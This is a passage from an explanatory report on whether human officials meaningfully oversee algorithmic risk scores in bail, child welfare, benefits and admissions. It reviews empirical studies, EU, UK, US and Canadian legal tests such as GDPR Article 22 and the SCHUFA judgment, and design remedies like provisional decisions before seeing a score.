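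The weaker judges also reacted more to other defendants' cases. After a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely moved. The arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant, and the drop in releases brought no detectable reduction in misconduct.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better judges reported giving more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The two groups also made different decisions about people they released. For defendants with the same score, the weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, while the better judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

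Angelova and colleagues interpret this as skill in using relevant information. But the study can't rule out that drug treatment or supervision might have prevented some misconduct. In that case, part of the better judges' success would come from helping people comply rather than from predicting who would. Under either explanation, a tool that only recommends release or detention would not have done what these judges did.

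The differences between judges were fairly stable, which suggests they weren't just luck. Judges' performance in the first half of the data predicted their performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones beat the tool. The "high-skill" group consists of every judge with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool, so some judges in it may have done worse. A court could not safely use these estimates to decide which judges should keep the power to override.

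### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study whether officials notice when a score is wrong. Call workers there decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

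For a time, the system miscalculated some inputs, often returning zero when the records showed another value. Workers saw the faulty scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares the two sets of scores for cases up to December 2017. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

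The tool influenced which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that met the mandatory threshold when correctly scored, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers were less influenced by scores that were wrong. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those marked by mistake because of the fault. They also caught scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher then received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

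These results are encouraging, but the fault tested only whether workers could notice that a score didn't fit the file. Workers could still look up the family's correct history in the county's data system, and they could draw on what the caller had said. Noticing a mismatch is easier than making better predictions than a tool that has the right data. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study failed at that harder task. Officials may therefore be useful as a check on a tool's malfunctions even if they can't improve on it when it works.

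The 57 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Workers may still have deferred to many mistaken flags, but the errors were often small, so many of these families probably had a correct score just under 18 and a good case for investigation anyway. The measure of success is incomplete too, because families that workers did not investigate could not be accepted for services.

The workers had all the inputs and, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later might not spot the same errors. An agency that relies on staff to catch errors should repeat this kind of test after a few years, when fewer employees remember working without a score.

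### Overrides that differ by race

Average accuracy doesn't show who is harmed by officials' departures from recommendations. In a 2019 talk, Albright presented *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, an earlier study of Kentucky's bail law. It covered 383,080 first bail decisions that 563 judges made about men between July 2009 and June 2013. The judges departed from the law's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

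Albright compared the gap between Black and white defendants before and after the law within each risk band. She then accounted for the charges and the defendant's record, and finally compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. Among low-risk defendants, the gap grew mostly because judges in whiter counties followed the new recommendations more. Among moderate-risk defendants, the gap grew even within the same judge's decisions.

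An auditor needs to separate differences between judges from differences in how each judge treats Black and white defendants. Suppose a judge in a mostly white county follows 60 percent of lenient recommendations and a judge in a more diverse county follows 40 percent. Black defendants will get fewer lenient decisions across the state, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Training judges about bias in individual cases would not close that gap. In later slides, Albright reports that the average response to the recommendations was about 15 points, and that it was 3.8 points smaller for a judge whose caseload had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants. Judges' backgrounds, local crime rates and elections did not explain the difference.

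The same slides compare what judges did with what would have happened if the recommendations had been automatic:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail without money, judges' decisions | 36.7% | 46.0% | 9.3 points |
| Bail without money, automatic rule | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.3 points |

The automatic rule would have reduced the gap by almost two thirds. Some of the gap would have remained because Black defendants more often had high scores. Measured as a ratio, inequality would have grown. The share without lenient bail was 1.2 times as high for Black defendants under the judges and would have been 1.6 times as high under the rule. But the share of Black defendants without lenient bail would have fallen from about 63% to 9%, which probably matters more to them than the ratio.

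Evidence from Allegheny County supports the opposite conclusion. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities in investigations than the workers did. They had found the same in an earlier paper, and the result held when they used updated data from the county. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in the racial gap after the county introduced the tool, with slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children.

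A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean better decisions, since workers could narrow it by investigating the wrong white families. But it shows that automating this tool could have made disparities worse, whereas automating Kentucky's recommendations would have narrowed the gap in percentage points. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) notes the same conflict between research on courts and research on child welfare. Whether automation widens or narrows disparities depends on the disparities in the scores and in officials' own judgment, and on the action the rule attaches to a score.

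Adding a score to human judgment may also reduce disparities without making the score binding. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The size of the reduction varied with the statistical method, and the estimates were imprecise.

### The argument for binding scores

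Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatically following the tool, at the judges' existing release rates, would have prevented about 300 offenses a year, counting missed court dates. They don't recommend automation for every judge, even if most judges make the tool's decisions worse, because it would also eliminate the overrides of the 10 percent who did better than the tool.

Supporters can also point to reforms that judges weakened. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

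Kentucky later tried something close to a binding rule, a program that automatically released without bail people arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, found that the program reduced total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

This is better evidence than a simulation because the state actually released these people. But the program could only require officials to release people, not detain them, and it covered only minor offenses. It doesn't support a rule that would automatically detain everyone above a certain score, where a mistake would put someone in jail and no official could correct it.

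Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 43 percent of the families whom the faulty system wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. If the score had been binding, the county would have investigated all of these families until somebody found the fault.

A binding rule wouldn't eliminate discretion either, because someone still has to enter the facts. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, including officers who administer Virginia's bail tool. One question on the tool is whether a defendant has a job, which the training defines as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer told her he would count work off the books, because he thought the question was really about how people spend their time. Another officer could reasonably disagree, and if the score were binding, that choice could decide whether someone went to jail.

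### Other aims and flawed records

The case for binding scores assumes that the tool measures what the law requires judges to consider. That is reasonable for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because judges there may consider only misconduct. The researchers warn that sentencing is different, because judges may pursue several aims at once and a tool often covers only some of them.

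Stevenson and Doleac estimated what would have happened if Virginia judges had followed the sentencing tool in every case. The largest change would have been a rise in the incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants. If judges were lenient toward young people because they believed youth makes a person less to blame, they may have made worse predictions but passed fairer sentences. In a comparison of reoffending rates, that leniency would appear only as an error.

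Child welfare has a similar problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a call worker may also need to consider whether the agency has just investigated the family, what the caller reported and how many investigators are available. A worker who doesn't investigate a family with a high score may agree that the risk is high but know that an investigator visited yesterday.

The records used to measure success can also be wrong. An arrest shows that police suspected someone, not that the person committed a crime, and police don't watch every neighborhood equally. A critic quoted by Government Technology, a trade publication, argued that if police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for similar conduct, the disparity will affect the algorithm's results. It will also affect any test of judges who disagree with the algorithm. For example, a judge might release a man despite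 a high score because his past arrests reflect heavy policing of his street. If police arrest him again for conduct they would overlook elsewhere, the new arrest will count as evidence that the tool was right and the judge was wrong.

This is a serious problem for studies that rely on new arrests, but it probably can't explain all of Angelova and colleagues' results. Most judges also did worse than the tool when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. That measure is flawed too, because it counts forgetting a hearing the same as fleeing.

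### A decision that someone can answer for

Some people would object to a binding score even if it measured the right thing and made fewer mistakes, because they think a person facing jail is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. A defense lawyer can ask a judge to explain a detention order, point out that the defendant missed court because of a hospital stay, and appeal if the judge ignores this. If Kentucky had made detention automatic for high scores, the judge could have said only that the points added up to 14. The legislators who wrote the rule could have defended it in general, but they would not have considered this defendant's case.

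Officials also have an interest in keeping their discretion. A Kentucky judge whom Albright quotes found it hard to defer to a mathematical model without really understanding it. If the score were binding, judges would have to announce decisions they could not explain and might believe were wrong.

A supporter of binding rules can reply that a published formula like Kentucky's is open to challenge and treats people with the same record alike. But the formula leaves out anything its twelve questions don't cover, such as the hospital stay.

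The right to an answerable decision is worth less, however, if the official barely considers the case. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. They then announced the decision in a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The judge was free to reject the score, but the defendant had little opportunity to give the judge a reason to.

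## Legal tests of whether a human really decided

Under some laws, an agency's duties depend on how much of a decision a person made. The agency may owe the claimant only the usual reasons and a chance to appeal if an official decided, but may need a statute that allows the practice, or have to offer review by a person, if software did. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to call a score advisory, and a lawyer who doubts that label needs to know which facts would disprove it.

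Some of these laws cover only software that replaces the official, so whether they apply depends on how much the official really contributed to the decision. Others also cover software that assists an official, so they can apply to an advisory score whether or not officials follow it.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public agency will usually need to rely on a law. A separate EU directive covers police and prosecutors and has a similar rule in its Article 11, so that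 article is the starting point for a legal review of a tool like VioGén.

In joint guidelines finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that an organization can't avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Even if an employee approves each result, the regulators regard the decision as solely automated when the employee routinely applies a machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

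Authority and competence are fairly easy to check from job descriptions and training records. Actual influence is harder to check, and the guidelines don't give an override rate below which a review is a token gesture. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, which have since approached the problem differently.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase errors. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their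 weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

Agencies give the same assurance about advisory scores. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender then "draws strongly" on it.

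Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition was met because software had calculated the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person. Any bank employee became involved only afterwards. For the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected people significantly, and producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

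The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. The bank could not have provided it either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the score works.

Under the 2018 guidelines, a lawyer asks whether the person at the end of the process did enough. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the lawyer can also start with the score, which no human helps produce, and ask how strongly the final decision depends on it. Having a conscientious employee with full authority to approve loans doesn't help a bank much if the bank still refuses almost every applicant with a low score.

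The CJEU held that credit scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute provided one. It also held that the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so an agency can't safely wait for a complaint before checking its system.

### What would prove that officials draw strongly on a score

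According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, the result in SCHUFA depended on a factual finding. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do and did not examine any loan files. Another court with different evidence could therefore reach a different result about a similar score.

The crucial finding was in effect an override rate, since it described how rarely banks lent to people with low scores. The judges did not ask whether a high score guaranteed a loan, so an agency probably can't defend itself by showing that its officials often reject favorable recommendations. If ICE were subject to the GDPR, the relevant figure would be how often its officers accept recommendations to detain, which is nearly always.

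An override rate alone can't prove that a score influenced decisions, so a claimant's lawyer should also look for an internal instruction that sets a cut-off, or for cases in which the agency corrected a mistaken score and then changed its decision.

The CJEU also left open how heavily a lender must rely on a score. It wrote of a lender that "draws strongly" on a score and of a score that plays "a determining role". It is enough if a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but it is unclear from the judgment whether 70 percent of cases would be enough.

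### Austria's employment service

Within two weeks, Austria's courts had to apply these ideas to a public agency. The public employment service, AMS, had been developing a system called AMAS since 2016. AMAS estimates a jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period, from ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health impairments, care responsibilities and earlier career. It then places the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and the group affects which support the person can get. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final choice of group. AMS planned to make the system mandatory from January 1, 2021.

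In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from that date unless AMS found a proper legal basis. It conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say. But nobody outside AMS could enforce these guidelines, and the authority thought some advisers might rely on the score alone. It also argued that shorter consultations would encourage advisers to adopt the score routinely.

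The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. It treated whether advisers would really use their discretion as a separate question about how AMS ran the system.

In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, relied on SCHUFA to set the ruling aside. It held that the advisers' final say could not keep AMAS outside Article 22, because the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and guidelines might show that advisers would not accept the result without question, but they did not rule out that the score would ultimately determine the group.

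The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings about how advisers would use the score, such as which other factors they would consider and how much weight they would give them. It also saw no provision in AMS's own statute that would authorize automated decisions, so AMS would need another legal basis if AMAS did fall under Article 22.

The Austrian ruling extends the SCHUFA test to an agency, AMS, that both made and used its score. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was concerned about a gap between a company that makes a score and another that uses it. The extension matters to other agencies with in-house models, which could argue that they have no such gap because they can explain both the score and the decision.

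The lower court ruled again on September 1, 2025, this time with findings on the advisers' role. It held that AMAS falls outside Article 22, according to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before making an assessment, and were allowed or even required to depart from the score. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. AMS also monitored how often advisers made corrections, so that it could step in if an adviser accepted every result.

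These arrangements are sensible, and some go well beyond what ICE's officers or Pennsylvania's judges had. But they describe only how AMS intended advisers to work. PPC Land gives no figure for how often advisers changed a classification, although a pilot had begun at the end of 2018 and the monitoring should have produced one. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive, which in effect left the regulator to prove that they would. Arguably, AMS should have had to prove that they wouldn't, since the GDPR makes an organization responsible for demonstrating its own compliance. A stricter court could have asked AMS for the pilot's override rates for each group.

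### Proof in an individual case

A regulator can challenge a whole system, but a person who wants an explanation has to show more than a regulator does. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) made this clear in June 2026, in a case about a man who had asked a credit agency how it had scored him. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal when a customer wanted to pay by invoice or in installments. It concluded that he was entitled to an explanation.

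The higher court set this aside because nobody had established that the company made a specific decision about him. The finding that scores were generally a decisive factor for the agency's customers was not enough to establish this, and neither was the possibility that the score had harmed him.

A claimant who gets a dated letter stopping a benefit can show that a decision was made, but someone whom a score moves to the back of a queue without notice may not know whether anyone made a decision, and needs the agency's records to find out.

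### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed and clarify that an organization may use one even where a person could have decided. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

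The change may never become law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that it was missing from a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's regulator, predicted in *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that negotiations would take at least two to three years. The GDPR proposals were still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Until both institutions adopt an amendment, the wording that the CJEU interpreted in 2023 continues to apply.

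### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets essential public benefits, along with several uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

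This exemption is available for performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparing an assessment. A supplier could argue that an advisory risk score qualifies because it only prepares the official's assessment.

However, the same article says a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Predicting someone's behavior from their personal data is profiling under the GDPR's definition, which the AI Act adopts, so a listed system that produces such scores is high-risk however little they influence officials. An agency that claims this exemption for an individual risk score has probably misread the article. The exemption better suits software that sorts incoming claim forms by type.

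A simple scoring sheet may also fall outside the AI Act because the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. If people chose the points by hand, as an agency might for a twelve-question form, the sheet may not count as AI, even if officials follow it in every case. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to systems that make such inferences.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and can disregard, override or reverse their output. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

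These duties concern what overseers are able to do. An agency could install an override button and train its officials about automation bias, and those officials could still accept every score. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, warnings about a tool's limits left bail decisions unchanged. Article 14 sets no minimum override rate and doesn't expressly require anyone to test a score's influence.

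The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems outside product regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus package*, a February 2026 timeline by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The EU then postponed that date through an amending law, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The new dates, which the National Law Review reported that month, are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

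Since February 2025, a related rule has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so a police force may again need to show what its officers contributed.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

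The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

This wording focuses on the person at the end of the process, as the EU regulators' guidelines did. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it. A UK agency could therefore argue that its caseworkers' review is meaningful even if the score usually determines the outcome. The claimant can respond by pointing to the reference to profiling, since a caseworker contributes little to a decision reached almost entirely through a score.

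The consequences are also milder than in the EU. An organization no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to take most solely automated decisions. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations saying whether a certain kind of review counts as meaningful involvement. If they do, whether a human was meaningfully involved could, for some systems, be legally decided by how the procedure is described, whatever officials do in practice.

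The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, described meaningful review in AI guidance that predates the Act. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other information and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

This test combines a count with a record, which makes it more practical than either alone. The Home Office's IPIC tool could have trouble passing it, since caseworkers reportedly don't have to explain why they accept a recommendation.

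### California's empty inventory

When a law covers even tools that only assist officials, there is no need to argue over how much a tool assists. California passed such a law in 2023. It requires an annual inventory of the high-risk systems state agencies use, defined as systems "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisions" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Their output can be a score, a classification or a recommendation.

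This definition covers an advisory score if the decision matters enough. Yet the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the first inventory, listed no systems. The department contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

The California Department of Technology's second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 and lists six systems in use, one in development and one that a university campus had tried and dropped. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the six include systems the state had failed to report the year before. Three of the six belong to the prison and parole department, including COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. Another scores unemployment claims for possible fraud. The two agencies responsible for these four systems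 had both answered the first survey.

The definition had not changed. According to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*, the technology department said it had reviewed agencies' answers in more detail and asked follow-up questions. For the first inventory, each agency had classified its own systems, and an agency that considers its score advice may not see it as part of a decision.

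Some of that thinking remained in the second inventory. One follow-up question was whether a system's output was "used for immediate decision making" or fed into a more comprehensive review. The California Department of Technology says its questions are derived from the statute, but a score that feeds into a longer review still assists a decision. The state transport agency wrote that it had withdrawn a traffic research tool because the tool did not "substantially assist" such decisions, but the word "substantially" isn't in the statute. The tool was probably outside the law anyway because it made no findings about individuals, but requiring substantial assistance could also exclude a risk score that does make such findings.

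The inventory also groups together systems that leave officials very different amounts of freedom:

| System | What follows from the output | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for prisoners' needs | A suggested rehabilitation plan | Staff can override it, and their training is never to use the score as the sole factor |
| California Static Risk Assessment | A score of 5 excludes a person from two community reentry programs and means "High Control" supervision on parole | The department cannot change an automated score |
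| Parole violation tool | A recommended level of response | Agents can choose another level but must identify factors that justify it |
| Unemployment fraud score | A high, medium or low risk rating that supports requests for more information | Staff review all output |

The second of these is close to a binding rule, at least for people who score 5. If someone disputes the automated score, the appeal goes to the county that reported the criminal record. For the parole tool, the department already produces a report on overrides in both directions, which an auditor would want to see, but the inventory doesn't include its figures.

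The law excludes the judicial branch, so a bail tool used by a California judge would not appear in the inventory, however heavily the judge relied on it.

California regulates private companies more narrowly. Regulations under its consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A bank could be exempt when using the same advisory score that would be covered at a state agency.

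### Colorado and Canada

Colorado's 2024 act on AI falls between these two approaches. As passed, it covers systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people, including decisions about essential government services. A substantial factor only has to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. A claimant would not need to show that officials usually follow the score, as banks did in OQ's case.

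The act applies to developers and to those who use AI while doing business in the state, so whether it covers public agencies is a separate question. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in August 2025 and postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026 to allow time for another attempt. Anyone relying on these definitions should check them against the current statute.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019, broadly defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. Departments must assess each system's impact on a scale from I to IV before using it. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

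The definition covers advisory scores, but the question of who really decided still arises at levels III and IV, because a department could formally satisfy the requirement by having an official approve every recommendation. The directive is also internal government policy and doesn't bind the courts, which can examine influence directly, as the court in *Mehrara* did.

### One benefits score under each test

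An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Two benefits offices use the same model, trained on past claims, to score each housing benefit claim from 1 to 10 for the risk of an incorrect payment. A 9 or 10 comes with a recommendation to suspend payment until the claimant proves their income, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Each office has 500 such claims a year.

In Office A, caseworkers see the score and the recommendation but not the reasons, and they have three minutes per claim. They suspend payment on 475 of 500 claims, an override rate of 5 percent. When the office hides the score for a comparable set of 500 claims, they suspend payment on 150. In Office B, caseworkers see the reasons, read the file and call the claimant. They suspend payment on 300 of 500 claims, an override rate of 40 percent, and on 250 when the score is hidden.

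| Test | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, regulators' guidelines | Probably solely automated | Not solely automated |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The score is probably a decision in itself | Probably not, but open to argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | Probably none | Yes |
| California's inventory law | Covered | Covered |
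| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Covered, if the office counts as a user | Covered, if the office counts as a user |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered |

Only the GDPR and UK tests distinguish between the two offices. The other tests treat the offices alike, so a lawyer can apply those tests without measuring anything, but they do less about the problem in Office A. In California, Office A would have to appear in an inventory. In Canada, if the impact were high, a person would have to make the final decision, and Office A could reply that a caseworker already does.

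What Office A must do next also depends on where it is. In the EU, it would have to stop unless a law authorized automated decisions and provided safeguards. In the UK, it could probably continue if it told claimants about the decision and gave them a way to contest it and reach a person.

The answers change if the score has milder consequences. If payments continued and a high score led only to a letter asking for payslips, an agency could argue that the decision has no significant effect, which would take it outside Article 22 and the UK rules no matter how closely caseworkers followed the score. California's definition has a similar condition, but the state's unemployment agency still listed its fraud score, whose output it describes as support for requesting more information. A request for documents can have a significant effect on someone who can't produce them in time and loses the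 benefit.

A third office shows the limits of the evidence that decided SCHUFA. Its caseworkers also suspend payment in 475 of 500 high-scoring cases, but they suspend 470 of them when the score is hidden, because they read the files and are just as suspicious without it. Its override rate is 5 percent, as in Office A. A court that saw only this rate could conclude that both offices draw strongly on the score. Yet the score led to 325 more suspensions in Office A and only 5 more in the third office.

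## Measures that make discretion real

Asking caseworkers to read the file before the score may help if they follow the score because it is the first thing they see, but it won't help if they follow it because a manager counts their disagreements. An agency therefore has to match its remedies to the causes it has found, and check later that staff haven't turned the remedies into formalities.

### Before the official sees the score

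One remedy for anchoring is to make officials record a provisional decision before they see the score. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick reactions and makes people reason. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. The steps mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, so staff who defer out of habit may gain the least.

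An auditor can also measure the score's influence directly by comparing officials' provisional and final decisions. This measure is imperfect, because officials who know a score is coming may put little effort into the provisional decision.

The main drawbacks of these measures are the time they take and the irritation they cause. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports that people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Officials asked for a provisional answer before seeing the score may enter "medium" for everyone or look up the score elsewhere first. An auditor can spot the first habit by checking whether an official's provisional answers ever vary.

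A second option is to show the score without a recommendation. This addresses officials' fear of blame, and Kentucky's bail decisions are good evidence that a recommendation influences officials separately from the score. But judging by the same evidence, removing a lenient recommendation would probably make officials harsher, as it seems to have done at ICE.

Removing the recommendation may also change little. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who reads a high risk score as advice to order a test. In their mathematical model, people who dislike going against such implied advice follow it too often, just as they would an explicit recommendation. An agency that deletes the words "recommend detention" but prints the score in red is still implicitly recommending detention, and it can no longer count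 overrides because there is no explicit recommendation to compare decisions with.

### Two scores for the same applicant

A single score can look more precise than it is. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, so a person's score may depend on which years of data the agency happened to use. Showing officials a range, such as 3 to 6, might stop them from treating the score as a fact. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends showing confidence levels. But people didn't change their bail decisions when Engel and Grgić-Hlača told them that a machine's predictions had low accuracy.

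*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured how much this uncertainty affects decisions when officials can't see it. The experiment took place at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring test scores and wanted another signal to help its admissions officers manage a growing number of applications.

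The researchers built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, using grades, essays, activities and other information from the application form. They trained one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. On applications not used in training, the models' AUCs were 0.869 and 0.878, so neither was clearly better. The researchers converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the best chance of admission.

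For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw only one model's score, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, or 73 percent. For these applicants, the researchers compared the admission rate when officers saw the higher score with the rate when they saw the lower one.

| | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference |
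|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 points |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | 0.42 points |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a substantial effect. That is right in percentage points, but so few applicants got in that a rise of 1.1 points would increase a person's chance of admission by more than a quarter. The experiment was also a fairly mild test, because when the models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average, and by only one point in almost half of those cases. Larger gaps had no consistent effect, though few applicants had them.

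Admission rates rose steadily with the score that officers saw. This doesn't show that officers used the score, because the researchers had trained both models to predict the university's own decisions. Officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it while discounting small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group without a score, so it didn't measure the effect of showing one.

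The result is weak evidence about immigration offices or welfare agencies. The admissions officers were experienced and read recommendation letters that the models didn't have. They used the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, with no cut-off or recommendation. These features may explain why the score had so little effect, but the researchers didn't vary them. They also didn't test whether showing uncertainty helps, since every officer saw only a number.

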